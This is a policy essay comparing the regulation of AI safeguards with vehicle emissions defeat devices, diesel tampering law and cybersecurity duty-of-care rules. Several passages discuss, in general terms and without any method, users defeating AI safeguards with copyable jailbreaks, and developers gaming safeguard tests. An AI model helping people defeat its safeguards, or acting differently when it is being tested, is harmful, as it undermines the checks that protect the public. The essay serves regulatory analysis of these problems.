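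Some American limits already applied outside the main cycle. Supplemental tests covering hard acceleration and air conditioning came in between 2000 and 2002, although software can be written to recognise those too. For certain pollutants, the rules also draw a straight line between the cold-weather and normal-temperature limits. If the limits were 10 units in the cold and 4 at normal temperature, a car tested halfway between should emit no more than about 7. The EPA may investigate a car that exceeds the line. If the car exceeds even the cold-weather limit, the current rules presume that it has a defeat device, though for most of these pollutants the manufacturer may try to prove otherwise. Since the 1998 settlements of an earlier scandal, truck engines have had a broader "not-to-exceed" limit, which covers a wide range of speeds and loads and was originally set at 1.25 times the laboratory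 standard.

Europe moved the test onto the road, a change it had begun planning before the scandal. A 2014 study by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT 2014), the non-profit that commissioned the West Virginia tests, used data from members of the EU working group that was designing the new procedure. In the final version, a technician attaches portable equipment to the car and drives for 90 to 120 minutes in town, on rural roads and on the motorway. Traffic, weather and route vary, so the software has no fixed pattern to recognise.

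Road measurements are less precise than laboratory ones, and many existing models would have failed the laboratory limit on the road. The EU therefore multiplied that limit by a "conformity factor" for road tests, which it has since lowered in steps.

| Applies to new models from | Conformity factor for NOx | Road limit for a diesel car with an 80 mg/km laboratory limit |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
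| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

The EU fixed the first two dates in 2016, with 1.5 as the second factor, and lowered that factor to 1.43 before it took effect. Under this ratcheting rule, manufacturers knew years ahead roughly what they would have to meet, and the allowance for measurement error shrank as the instruments improved. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, arguing that the factors unlawfully weakened the limit. They won in 2018 but lost on appeal in 2022 because the court held that they had no standing.

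The United States did not adopt a road standard at the same time, and according to WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017), it still had none for passenger cars that year.

### Coglianese's argument and the reply

In *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), Cary Coglianese argues that Volkswagen exposed a weakness in performance standards generally. Such a standard, he writes, "can only be as good as a regulator's ability to monitor outcomes". The firm chooses how to comply and will look for the way that suits it best. If the test measures the public goal imperfectly, the cheapest way to pass may do little for that goal.

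The EPA had handled a similar case before Volkswagen's. In *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Nash describe how truck engine makers in the 1990s programmed engines that met the emissions limit at the tested speeds and loads but saved fuel on long drives. The trucks emitted more than a million excess tons of NOx. The manufacturers denied using defeat devices and settled in 1998 for $83 million.

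Some of Coglianese's examples involve no cheating. American air bags first had to pass a crash test with a dummy the size of an average man, and air bags that passed killed children and small adults in minor accidents. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, he also describes child-resistant medicine bottles that adults found so hard to open that many left them open, which raised the risk of poisoning. Regulators eventually required bottles that adults could open and children could not. An AI rule that counted only blocked requests would have a similar flaw, because a filter could score perfectly by refusing almost everything. A safeguard test could measure false refusals as well as bypasses.

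Defenders of performance-based rules could reply that these were faults in particular tests, which regulators repaired by adding smaller crash-test dummies and testing cars on the road. The ban on defeat devices also covered what the tests missed, and without it Volkswagen could have argued that its cars were legal. Coglianese would accept much of this. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), he says he is not arguing that such rules should never be used, and that regulators should examine how they will enforce them.

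The reply is convincing about the design of the rule but less so about its enforcement. By 2011 the EPA had the ban, the disclosure duty, the power to vary its tests and experience from the truck-engine case, yet it still missed Volkswagen for years. Europe had the ban too, but carmakers sold millions of cars there by interpreting one exception generously. Road testing is a more reliable fix because it removes most of the benefit of recognising the laboratory, whether or not an official suspects anything.

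### Where the comparison with AI holds

Legally, an AI developer that trains its classifier on known test prompts resembles the maker of the air bag more than Volkswagen. The classifier works the same way for everyone, and nothing in it detects whether it is being tested and lowers protection when it is not, so a ban copied from car law would probably not cover it. Testing with prompts the developer has not seen would expose the weakness.

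A ban on defeat devices would be useful against a developer that ran its filters at full strength only for accounts it knew belonged to inspectors. A drafter could forbid any design that weakens a safeguard in conditions users can reasonably be expected to create, and require the developer to list every condition in which protection drops. Anthropic would have to list and justify its release of Mythos 5 to trusted partners with fewer safeguards. The European experience suggests that drafters should write the exceptions narrowly from the start. An exception for "system performance", for example, could let a company switch off a slow filter whenever its servers were busy, possibly for most of the day.

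Unlike people who try to defeat AI safeguards, Volkswagen's customers were not trying to make their cars pollute, and most did not know that they did. Some owners do remove emissions controls, but that is a separate problem. Driving conditions such as hills and cold weather also do not change in response to a better catalytic converter, so a car that passes a realistic road test should keep passing until its parts wear out. An AI safeguard can pass an honest, varied test in March and fail in June, even though the developer has changed nothing, because users have found a new bypass. Varied testing solves the problem of a dishonest manufacturer, but a rule for AI also needs to require repeated testing with new attacks.

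Averages mislead in AI as well. Damage from NOx depends on the total emitted, so a brief excess on a hill matters little if the whole trip is clean. But a safeguard that blocks 99.9% of attempts may still fail badly if one of the others gets through and produces a method that people can copy.

### The precedent judged by the five questions

Emissions law mainly binds the manufacturer, which regulators can find and which controls the design. But Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that the work was divided, with the supplier Bosch writing the defeat software and Volkswagen switching it on. Work on AI products is divided in similar ways, for example when one company supplies a filter and another sets its rules.

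Outsiders found Volkswagen's bypass cheaply. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) record that the West Virginia team received about $69,000 for the project. The team could test a car without the manufacturer's permission, whereas researchers who test a hosted AI model need an account, which the company can close.

Emissions rules respond very slowly to cheating. The affected Volkswagens went on sale from the 2009 model year, but the EPA did not act until 2015 and approved the first repair in January 2017. Courts are still interpreting the European definition of a defeat device. *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Landesgericht Steyr (Austria)* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) sets out new questions about Volkswagen's devices that an Austrian court sent to the Court of Justice in November 2025. An AI rule would need a separate duty to repair a bypass while fault is still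 in dispute.

*What do legitimate users lose?* Owners who had bought the cars in good faith had to have them modified or seek compensation. The 2025 ruling lets national courts cap that compensation at 15% of the purchase price if the amount is still adequate. A customer whose work depends on an AI model could face a comparable loss if a regulator restricts the model because its developer cheated.

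Emissions law does best at making a breach provable. Instruments measure emissions in grams, the manufacturer must explain a suspicious result, and the American rules in force in 2011 required it to keep most certification records for eight years. Proof became difficult in Europe once it depended on whether an engine really needed protection, because the manufacturer held most of the evidence. An AI developer would have a similar advantage if it could justify a weakened filter on technical grounds, so the developer should have to prove that justification.

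## When the owner removes the control: the law on emissions tampering

Some diesel owners deliberately remove the emission controls from their own trucks, often with products made and sold for that purpose. The legal term for this is tampering. These owners resemble the users who defeat AI safeguards more closely than Volkswagen does, and American regulators have dealt with them for decades.

### What owners remove, and who sells the means

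Modern diesel pickups have exhaust recirculation and a soot filter, as Volkswagen's cars did. Most newer ones also have a catalyst that breaks down the remaining NOx with diesel exhaust fluid (DEF), a urea solution that the owner has to top up. Software manages these controls, so an owner who removes the hardware generally has to change the software too. Roberts and Lockridge (2026), in *Justice Department Pulls Back on Criminal Prosecution of Diesel Emissions Deletes*, describe the usual kit for removing a filter as a replacement length of exhaust and a "tuner", software that lets the engine run without the filter. Removing every control is called a "full delete".

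According to EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), owners tamper mainly to avoid the cost and time of maintaining the controls, or to get more power or better fuel economy. Haulage firms also lose income while a truck is in the workshop. Worn-out parts seem to explain only some of the tampering, because about half of the trucks in EPA's data were three years old or less when their owners deleted the controls.

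Some suppliers write the delete software, others make the pipes, and online dealers and repair shops resell and install both. EPA identified 32 makers of delete software with 57 product lines. Many businesses in the wider car parts trade are tiny. Justin Savage, a lawyer who represents the industry's trade association, told a congressional subcommittee that people often run these businesses out of garages on tight margins (*Testimony of Justin A. Savage*, 2025).

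### Two bans and their penalties

The Clean Air Act separately bans removing an emission control and supplying the parts to defeat one. The first ban applies to anyone, owner or mechanic, who knowingly removes or disables a control after the vehicle's sale. The second applies to anyone who makes, sells, offers or installs a part if "a principal effect" of it is to defeat a control and the person knows, or should know, that buyers will use it that way. A prosecutor can therefore prove a breach from a catalogue, without finding an altered truck. Because the law says "a" principal effect, not "the" principal effect, the seller of a tuner that adds horsepower and switches off a filter cannot escape the ban by advertising only the horsepower.

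Under the regulations in eCFR, the maximum civil penalty for tampering in 2025 was $59,114 per vehicle for a manufacturer or dealer and $5,911 per vehicle for anyone else. The maximum for each illegal part was also $5,911, so a firm that sold 10,000 illegal tuners could in theory owe $59 million.

An owner may still disable a control during a repair or a temporary emergency if they restore it afterwards. Since 1974 EPA has also tolerated modifications when there is a "reasonable basis", such as test results, to conclude that they do not worsen emissions. Sellers often establish this through California's air regulator. Savage calls the regulator's approval process "arduous and costly" and would prefer private certification.

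### What the manufacturer has to build

Manufacturers must also fit on-board diagnostics, a system that checks whether the emission controls are working and, if they are not, turns on the "check engine" light and stores a fault code. The system checks components but does not measure the exhaust. Delete software overrides it, so a truck with no filter can show no fault. According to Savage, California will certify a vehicle whose diagnostics miss certain faults if the manufacturer pays $25 to $50 per missing function, up to $500 a vehicle.

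Manufacturers have a second duty under section 1068.50 of the federal regulations, which applies from model year 2027. An engine must meet its emission limits at every setting in the "practically adjustable" range. If a mechanic can easily turn a fuel-mixture screw past its stop, the manufacturer has to show that the engine meets the limits with the screw turned all the way. The manufacturer can avoid this by making the setting hard enough to reach, which the rule defines for physical adjustments as follows.

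| Engine power | Who makes the adjustment | Tools | Time limit | Limit on cost of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 kW | A typical user | Ordinary hand tools | 15 minutes | $30 |
| 30 to 560 kW | A qualified mechanic | Hand tools, and supplies on sale in shops or online | 60 minutes | $60 |
| Above 560 kW | A qualified mechanic | Any available | 60 minutes | None |

A setting counts as adjustable if the person in the second column can change it within these limits. The dollar limits are in 2020 dollars and rise with consumer prices. They exclude labour and tools, and the time limits exclude time spent shopping for tools. An older test for carburettor screws, which CustomsMobile reprints, used half an hour or $20 in 1978 dollars (about $80 in 2020 dollars).

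The rule disregards "extraordinary measures", such as drilling through a cap or making a special tool. But for an engine in the middle group, using a special tool is no longer extraordinary once someone sells it online. The manufacturer's lock may then fail the test although neither the lock nor the rule has changed. EPA can buy engines to check them, and if it learns that mechanics are getting past a lock, it can make the manufacturer treat the setting as adjustable in later model years.

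AI safeguards need a similar rule, because a bypass becomes much easier to use once it is published. Suppose an expert needs a week to find a jailbreak that anyone can then copy from a forum in a minute. A test modelled on the engine rule would count the bypass as taking a week while the method was secret and a minute once it was public. As under the engine rule, the developer would have to show that its model was safe in any state that an ordinary user could easily put it in.

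The rule is weaker on software, which matters more for AI. A programmable setting counts as adjustable if an experienced mechanic can change it with any available tool, including a device that alters computer code. Yet the next sentence exempts settings protected by a password or encryption, as long as the manufacturer takes adequate care to keep the passwords and keys secret, and it sets no minimum strength for that protection. If a tuner on open sale gets past the encryption, the manufacturer can argue that the setting is exempt, while EPA can argue that it is adjustable because the tuner is an available tool. An AI rule should not exempt a named type of lock, because doing so brings back the main fault of a prescriptive rule.

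The EU's Euro 7 regulation, adopted in 2024, also requires manufacturers to design vehicles to limit weaknesses that would let someone tamper with the emission controls or the odometer, among other systems, during the vehicle's life. Under its original timetable, it applies to new types of car and van from 29 November 2026, and to new types of lorry and bus from May 2028. It leaves the test methods to more detailed rules and has no equivalent of the American figures in minutes and dollars, so the regulation itself is closer to a general duty. Its advantage is that the duty covers both software and hardware, with no exemption for encryption.

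### Counting the tampered trucks

In a 2020 report, EPA tried to measure how much pollution tampering causes. DieselNet's *US EPA confirms widespread emission tampering in diesel pickups* (2020) called it apparently the first such attempt anywhere. The investigators could not inspect a random sample of trucks, so they counted sales of delete tuners and software files, using records from about five years of civil investigations. They assumed that each sale meant one altered truck, which was reasonable because makers usually lock each copy to a single vehicle.

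The records confirmed 352,109 full deletes between 2009 and 2019. For some products EPA had only a distributor's figures, so it estimated that distributor's share of total sales at 25%, 50% or 75%. If a distributor with an assumed 50% share had sold 1,000 tuners, EPA counted 2,000. These estimates raised the total to 557,478, or about 15% of the pickups of that size class built since 2003. The share was 9% when counting only confirmed sales.

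For each group of trucks, EPA then multiplied the number of vehicles by their remaining miles and by the extra pollution per mile. In tests, removing all the controls increased a truck's NOx emissions by a factor of 30 to 300. The lifetime excess came to about 570,000 tons of NOx and 5,000 tons of soot and other particles. The extra NOx was equivalent to adding more than nine million untampered pickups to the road.

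EPA presents the figure as a summary of its own cases, not a national estimate. The true number could be higher, because 12 product lines had no sales data and the count left out trucks with altered software but intact hardware. It could also be lower if some buyers never installed what they bought. The choice of 25%, 50% or 75% was little more than an informed guess, and over a third of the total depends on it. Even so, the confirmed figure is large enough to show that the ban had not stopped the trade.

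An AI regulator would struggle to count uses of a jailbreak the way EPA counted sales of tuners. Makers lock each tuner to a single vehicle so that every customer has to pay, and EPA later used their invoices to work out how many they had sold. A jailbreak prompt is text that people can copy for free. The best records of its use are the developer's logs, if the developer keeps them and can recognise the prompt.

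### The drive against sellers

EPA made products that defeat vehicle emissions controls a national enforcement priority from October 2019 to September 2023. EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* reports 172 civil cases with $55.5 million in penalties, and 17 criminal cases with $5.6 million in penalties and a combined 54 months in prison. The agency concentrated on makers and sellers and encouraged states to reduce demand, for example by inspecting vehicles.

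EPA's *Advanced Flow Engineering, Inc., Clean Air Act Settlement* alleges that aFe, a Californian parts maker, made or sold at least 63,000 illegal exhaust products between 2014 and 2021. The settlement required the company to stop selling at least 554 products, destroy its stock of them in phases, and end technical support and warranty cover for those it had already sold. EPA expected this one settlement to prevent about 12,000 sales a year.

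The penalty was $250,000 because the company could not afford more. That is about $4 per product, compared with a legal maximum of $4,819 in 2020. KT Performance, a smaller firm that had sold and installed roughly 2,833 delete products, paid $52,284, an amount also limited by what it could afford, according to EPA. A seller who knows that the fine will be limited to what he can pay may treat it as a business expense. The order to stop trading and the risk of prison probably deter such a seller more.

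EPA measured the initiative's success mainly in cases, penalties and projected cuts in pollution, which don't show whether fewer owners were removing their emissions controls by 2023. DieselNet's *US DOJ will no longer pursue criminal charges* (2026) reports that the agency's page on the initiative gives no details of enforcement in 2024 and 2025.

### The end of criminal prosecutions

On 21 January 2026, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges for tampering with on-board diagnostics. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reports that Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche also told prosecutors in a memo to drop pending cases. The decision affected more than a dozen cases and over 20 investigations. Guillén (2026) notes in *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions 'defeat devices'* that defeat devices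 had been a major enforcement area under both the first Trump administration and Biden.

The decision depended on a gap in the Act. The two bans carry only civil penalties. To bring criminal charges, prosecutors had used a different section, under which anyone who knowingly tampers with a monitoring device "required to be maintained or followed" under the Act faces up to two years in prison. They argued that on-board diagnostics were such a device. Tracy Coiteux, who co-owned an auto-body shop and appealed her conviction in 2025, argued that they were not, because nothing in the Act requires anyone to maintain them.

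Savage's testimony gives the case for the defence in more detail. Congress put the vehicle rules in a separate part of the Act that has no criminal penalties. He argues that the section prosecutors used was meant for equipment that measures emissions directly, such as the monitor in a factory chimney. In 1993 an EPA enforcement memo stated that car dealers and repair shops could not be prosecuted for tampering. The agency publicly took the opposite view only in December 2020, after the conduct for which Coiteux was convicted.

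The 1993 memo is Savage's best evidence, because people should be able to tell in advance whether they are risking prison. He is less convincing when he argues that the prosecutors' theory would make it a felony to drive with the "check engine" light on. As he quotes it, the section punishes anyone who falsifies, tampers with, renders inaccurate or fails to install a monitor, and a driver who ignores a warning light does none of these.

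EPA's career lawyers disagreed with the defence. According to CBS News, they wrote in an internal memo that the law requires diagnostics to be maintained in "multiple respects", and that Congress wanted vehicles to stay clean in everyday use as well as when sold. Andy Mergen, a former Justice Department appeals lawyer, questioned whether the department had been rigorous enough before it effectively admitted that it had been wrong to bring a case it had won. The appeal court had not ruled on Coiteux's argument when the policy changed.

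Some earlier convictions have also been pardoned or had their penalties reduced. President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a mechanic whose company had disabled the diagnostics on at least 344 commercial trucks, after Lake had served seven months. In March 2026 a court ended the probation of the seller Rudy's Performance Parts early and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines, according to Sidley, the company's law firm, where Savage is a partner.

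Tampering and the sale of delete products remain illegal. National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) explains that civil cases can continue, that many states have their own bans, and that a later administration could still prosecute because the time limit for bringing charges is five years. Prosecutors have also kept pursuing tampering alongside other crimes such as smuggling. However, EPA sent the Justice Department fewer civil cases in 2025. National Law Review separately reported that in January 2026 EPA also rejected California's truck inspection programme for out-of-state vehicles. That decision limits what California, the most active state, can do.

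An AI rule should define any criminal offence explicitly. Prosecutors in the truck cases depended on a phrase that Congress may have meant for chimneys, so one administration could abandon years of work by reading it differently.

### When the control burdens the honest owner

If a diesel truck runs out of diesel exhaust fluid (DEF) or its emissions system detects a fault, the software reduces the engine's power, which is called derating. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Inducements related to SCR* (2024) makes this compulsory for new heavy-duty engines from model year 2027, though manufacturers had already been building it in for years. Under earlier guidance, a truck in the final stage of derating could go no faster than 5 mph, according to Transport Topics' *EPA to Curb DEF Shutdowns in New and Existing Trucks*.

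The penalty also fell on owners who had done nothing wrong. According to a fact sheet from EPA (2026), a failed sensor can trigger it even when the tank is full and the exhaust is clean. In 2021 a sensor error caused failures across all vehicle and engine brands and led to an industry-wide recall. A farmer whose tractor stops at harvest may lose far more than the cost of the fluid. A penalty triggered by a faulty sensor is the diesel equivalent of a false refusal, and it gives honest people a reason to buy a delete kit. Some switch to older machines instead. A speaker quoted in Western Ag Network's *EPA Takes Action on DEF Failures* said that trucks, tractors and combines from before DEF sell at a premium. An AI developer whose filters block ordinary work similarly risks losing users to open-weight models that have no filters.

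The government has responded in stages (EPA, 2026). In August 2025 it asked manufacturers to soften the penalty. Farm machinery would get up to 100 hours before shutdown instead of four, and trucks that ran out of diesel exhaust fluid would lose power gradually before being held to 25 mph. In March 2026 it told manufacturers that they could replace the unreliable sensors with ones that measure NOx. It has also issued right-to-repair guidance, under which manufacturers must give owners, on reasonable terms, the same repair information they give their own service centres, but can keep proprietary software secret.

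In July 2026 EPA went further and proposed to abolish derating on new engines. A visible or audible alert would replace it, and the driver could keep driving, according to an EPA press release (2026). By mid-November fleets were still waiting for the final rule, according to *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (Clark, 2026).

Environmental groups object that this removes the main reason to keep the system working. Environmental Protection Network argues in *EPN Comments on Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) that control of NOx would become "effectively voluntary". In *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), NRDC and seven other groups estimate that if only 2% of heavy vehicles ran without DEF, total NOx emissions from all heavy vehicles between 2027 and 2055 would rise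 by 21% to 38%. The 2% is an assumption, and nobody knows how many drivers would ignore the alert. A gallon of DEF costs about $3.50 and lasts for around 50 gallons of diesel, so skipping it saves only about seven cents per gallon of fuel, and the greater temptation is probably to leave a broken system unrepaired.

The earlier changes seem better targeted than the July proposal. Longer grace periods and better sensors help owners who get false alarms while keeping the penalty for those who let the urea tank run dry, whereas an alert alone treats both groups the same. Running an engine without urea would still count as tampering under the existing regulations, but enforcing that would mean finding individual drivers.

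The proposal may also create a problem under the adjustability rule, which treats the level in the DEF tank as something an owner can adjust. Whether the engine must meet emissions standards at a given level depends on how likely owners are to let the tank reach it, and derating makes an empty tank unlikely. Without derating, a manufacturer could find it harder to argue that the engine needn't meet the standards with an empty tank.

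### Sellers, owners and the five questions

The Act covers nearly everyone, but EPA mostly pursued sellers, which almost certainly achieved more per case. If EPA had brought its 172 civil cases against individual owners, it would have dealt with 172 of more than half a million tampered trucks. A single settlement with aFe was expected to prevent 12,000 sales a year. Sellers also advertise and keep invoices, which makes them easier to find and a breach easier to prove. Without a second count of tampered trucks, however, nobody can say how far this approach reduced tampering overall.

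Targeting sellers has limits that would be more serious for AI. Stopping a seller does not restore the trucks already altered, and buyers can turn to another seller. Suppliers of jailbreaks may have no company to fine or stock to destroy, and many give the method away. A ban on supply would work best against paid services that depend on customers finding them. Against free prompts, a developer that hosts its own model can change the safeguard for every user at once, which truck makers cannot do.

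EPA learned of new bypasses slowly. Investigators bought products, tested them and demanded sales records. The trucks' own diagnostics might have revealed the tampering, but the software that removed the controls had also disabled them. The response was even slower. Troy Lake's company disabled diagnostics between 2017 and 2020, and he pleaded guilty in 2024. When EPA finds a weak lock under the adjustability rule, its power to revise the adjustable range is meant for later model years. A drafter who applied the test of time, tools and cost to AI would still need to add a separate duty to repair products already in use.

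## Reasonable security: the duty of care in cybersecurity

Companies that store other people's data have long faced attackers who study each new defence and look for a way past it, much as users do with AI safeguards. In that respect, cybersecurity resembles the AI problem more than vehicle emissions do. American and European lawmakers mostly began with a general duty to take "reasonable" or "appropriate" care, and regulators and industry bodies have since added much detail, some of which became outdated. They have also added a duty, which emissions law lacked, to repair newly found weaknesses within weeks in systems already in use.

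### Hand's test for a precaution

The general duty comes from the law of negligence, under which people pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. In the Second Circuit's *The Tj Hooper* (1932), the American judge Learned Hand held that a trade's common practice does not settle what counts as reasonable care. In March 1928 the tugs Hooper and Montrose were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast a storm warning, but neither tug had a working receiver, and few owners supplied one at the time. The court still held the tugs' owners liable. A receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

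Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, turned the idea into a formula. The barge Anna C, loaded with flour, broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944, hit a tanker and sank. Her attendant had gone ashore the day before, so nobody noticed the leak in time to pump her out. To decide whether her owner should have kept someone aboard, Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

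B < P × L

He concluded that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have had an attendant aboard during working hours. He put no figures into the formula, and courts rarely do.

Suppose an AI developer is deciding whether to add a filter against requests for ransomware. Without it, the model has a 10% chance each year of contributing to a $50 million attack, an expected loss of $5 million. The filter lowers the chance to 2% and costs $2 million a year, including the cost to honest customers whose requests it blocks. Because some risk remains, the filter's cost should be compared with the $4 million reduction in expected loss rather than the full $5 million. The reduction is greater than the cost, so the duty of care requires the developer to add the filter.

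Now suppose users find a way past the filter after three months and the developer does nothing. The chance is 2% for the first three months and 10% for the remaining nine, or about 8% overall.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Chance of the attack | Expected loss | Saving | Owed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | None | 10% | $5 million | None | |
| Filter that users never defeat | $2 million | 2% | $1 million | $4 million | Yes |
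| Filter that users defeat after three months | $2 million | 8% | $4 million | $1 million | No |
| Filter with $1 million of prompt repairs | $3 million | 2% | $1 million | $4 million | Yes |

The filter is worth buying only if it is also repaired. A court that assessed the filter without considering repairs could wrongly conclude that it was worth buying or that it was not.

In Carroll Towing, P was the probability that the barge would break loose. It depended on tides, traffic and other crews, none of which changed because an attendant was aboard. But the probability that someone bypasses an AI safeguard depends partly on how people react to the safeguard, as well as on how many are trying and whether one of them publishes a method. By trial, everyone knows the bypass happened, which makes it seem more likely than it did beforehand.

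The uncertainty is worse when the potential loss is very large. If a model's help with a pathogen could cause $50 billion of damage, a developer clearly owes a $5 million safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of that damage by 1 in 1,000, but clearly doesn't owe one that lowers it by 1 in 100,000, and nobody has the data to distinguish between the two.

Hand's test works much better once a bypass is known. If a working method is posted on a public forum and the chance of the $50 million attack rises to 50%, a repair that removes the danger is worth up to $25 million. Most repairs cost far less, so a court can find the developer careless without determining the exact probability. The test supports a firm duty to repair known bypasses, but gives much less guidance on how strong a safeguard must be at launch.

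### Wyndham and LabMD

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has applied a similar test to data security. Its governing statute bans "unfair or deceptive" practices. Orrick's *Third Circuit to Wyndham* (2015) lists three requirements for unfairness: the practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury, consumers must be unable to reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh the injury.

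The hotel company Wyndham challenged the FTC's use of this power. Hackers had entered its network three times in 2008 and 2009, causing at least $10.6 million in fraud losses, according to National Law Review's *Third Circuit Says FTC Can Regulate Corporate Cybersecurity Policies*. Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told companies which security measures the law required. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected that argument. Cooley's *Third Circuit Upholds the FTC's Data Security Enforcement Authority* explains that the statute put companies on notice that they had to weigh the probability and expected size of the harm against the cost of better security, a test close to Hand's formula.

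The FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewall at critical points and had left some default passwords in place, so the court did not have to decide how good a firewall must be. The court remarked that after the second hack the risk of liability "should have been painfully clear" (quoted in JD Supra). It also thought that companies could learn from the FTC's guidebook and earlier complaints what was expected of them. It ruled only that the case could go ahead. Wyndham settled later that year, agreeing to a 20-year security programme with yearly audits.

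A different appeals court made the power harder to use. LabMD was a small medical laboratory whose billing manager had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, exposing a file with data on about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the company to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. The court threw the order out in *LabMD v Fed Trade Commission*, in an opinion by Tjoflat (2018). It assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness was unfair, but objected that the order prohibited nothing in particular and held the company to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

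A violation of the order would have been hard to prove. As the Washington Legal Foundation (2018) explains, the FTC can enforce an order only with clear and convincing evidence of a violation. Suppose the FTC's expert testifies that a reasonable programme includes a certain kind of monitoring, and LabMD's expert testifies that it does not. The judge could not settle the disagreement from the order and would have to decide what it required when the company already faced punishment.

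Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) noted that most of the FTC's existing data security orders had similar wording. The agency responded with more specific orders, which since 2019 have typically required measures such as staff training, access controls and encryption, as well as yearly risk assessments.

The two rulings are compatible. A legislature can impose a broad duty, but an order against a particular company must specify what the company has to do. A statute requiring AI developers to "take reasonable care that users cannot easily defeat your safeguards" might survive, but a court order against one developer in the same words probably would not. The order could instead name the bypass, set a repair date and require the developer to retest with the original method and variations on it. FTC orders commonly last 20 years, so an order that named a particular filter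 would soon have the weaknesses of any prescriptive rule.

### The European "state of the art"

Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required "appropriate" security for personal data since May 2018. A company must consider the state of the art, the cost of the measures, the nature of its data processing, and the likelihood and severity of the risk. These are Hand's variables plus the state of the art. The article lists encryption and regular testing as examples of security measures. A company that violates it can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

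The regulation does not define "state of the art". German law, where the phrase has a longer history, places it between a lower standard, which covers methods that most practitioners already use, and a higher one, which extends to research findings that nobody has yet turned into a product. "State of the art" covers advanced methods that work in practice and that firms can obtain, even if most have not adopted them. The tug owners' missing radio would have fitted that description.

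Like other general duties, this one becomes stricter without an amendment, but it is harder to apply when the best method belongs to one company. If a leading AI developer keeps its most effective classifier secret, a smaller rival cannot obtain it, and a court may struggle to learn that it exists. A drafter could solve part of this problem by defining the state of the art as methods that developers have published or that a firm can license.

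In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about hackers who had taken data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that the hack did not by itself prove that the agency's security was inadequate, but that the agency had to prove its measures were appropriate, because the EU's data protection regulation makes the holder of the data accountable. Both rulings would suit AI safeguards. A single jailbreak should not prove that a developer violated the standard, since no developer can stop them all. The developer should have to prove that its safeguards were appropriate, because it holds the test results and logs that would show how hard it tried.

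### Why firms and regulators wanted more detail

A duty of reasonable care leaves a security manager unsure what to buy. New York's Part 500, which has bound banks, insurers and other state-licensed financial firms since 2017, is much more specific. It requires yearly penetration tests, encryption, and a report to the state within 72 hours of a serious incident. Amendments adopted in 2023 took full effect in November 2025 and extended multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a phone, to almost anyone who logs in to a covered firm's systems. The firm's security chief may approve an equally secure alternative in writing but must review it every year. With this kind of exception, firms can adopt better methods without regulators having to repeal a prescriptive rule, as long as someone checks the approvals.

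The payment card industry went further without legislation. Its standard, PCI DSS, binds merchants through their contracts with banks and card networks. It has hundreds of detailed requirements, such as installing critical software fixes within a month of release. The retailer Target passed its compliance assessment in September 2013, but within three months criminals had stolen about 40 million card numbers from it. The current version of the standard lets a company use another method if it shows that the method meets a requirement's stated objective.

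Several American states reward firms for adopting such frameworks instead of requiring them to. Ohio's law, in force since November 2018, offers a safe harbour: a company sued for negligence over a data breach has a defence if its written security programme "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When the publisher revises the framework, the company has a year to conform to the new version. Utah has a similar law, and Connecticut bars punitive damages against firms that qualify.

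Ohio's method appeals to small companies that could never prove reasonable care without a framework to rely on, and its one-year rule modestly raises the standard over time. Courts must still decide whether a programme "reasonably" conformed, so some uncertainty remains. For AI safeguards, the main obstacle is the lack of a mature framework. A safe harbour tied to developers' own frameworks would protect the company that had promised least. One tied to a weak common standard would prevent courts from ruling as Hand did in the radio case, because a firm could defend itself by following industry custom even when the whole industry had fallen behind.

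### How the password rule aged

Many office workers have had to change their password every 60 or 90 days, on the theory that a thief who had stolen or guessed the old one would soon lose access. NIST guidance from the early 2000s helped spread forced changes and rules about mixing capitals, digits and symbols, and other bodies copied them into their own standards.

People responded to forced password changes by altering their passwords as little as possible. In 2010 Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter studied old passwords from more than 7,700 accounts at the University of North Carolina, where users had to change them every three months. Given a user's earlier password, their software worked out a later one in under three seconds for about 41% of the accounts. For about 17%, it needed fewer than five guesses, few enough to try on an ordinary login page. The rule was meant to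 stop attackers who already had an old password, but it offered little protection against them.

In 2017 NIST advised against routine password changes and told organisations to require a new password when there was evidence that someone had stolen the old one. Bill Burr, who had written the original guidance, told the Wall Street Journal that he regretted much of it. NIST's 2025 edition prohibited routine changes. But the card industry kept its 90-day rule until March 2024, almost seven years after NIST changed its advice, and still applies it in some cases when a password is the only check. A merchant that followed the better advice in the meantime risked failing its audit.

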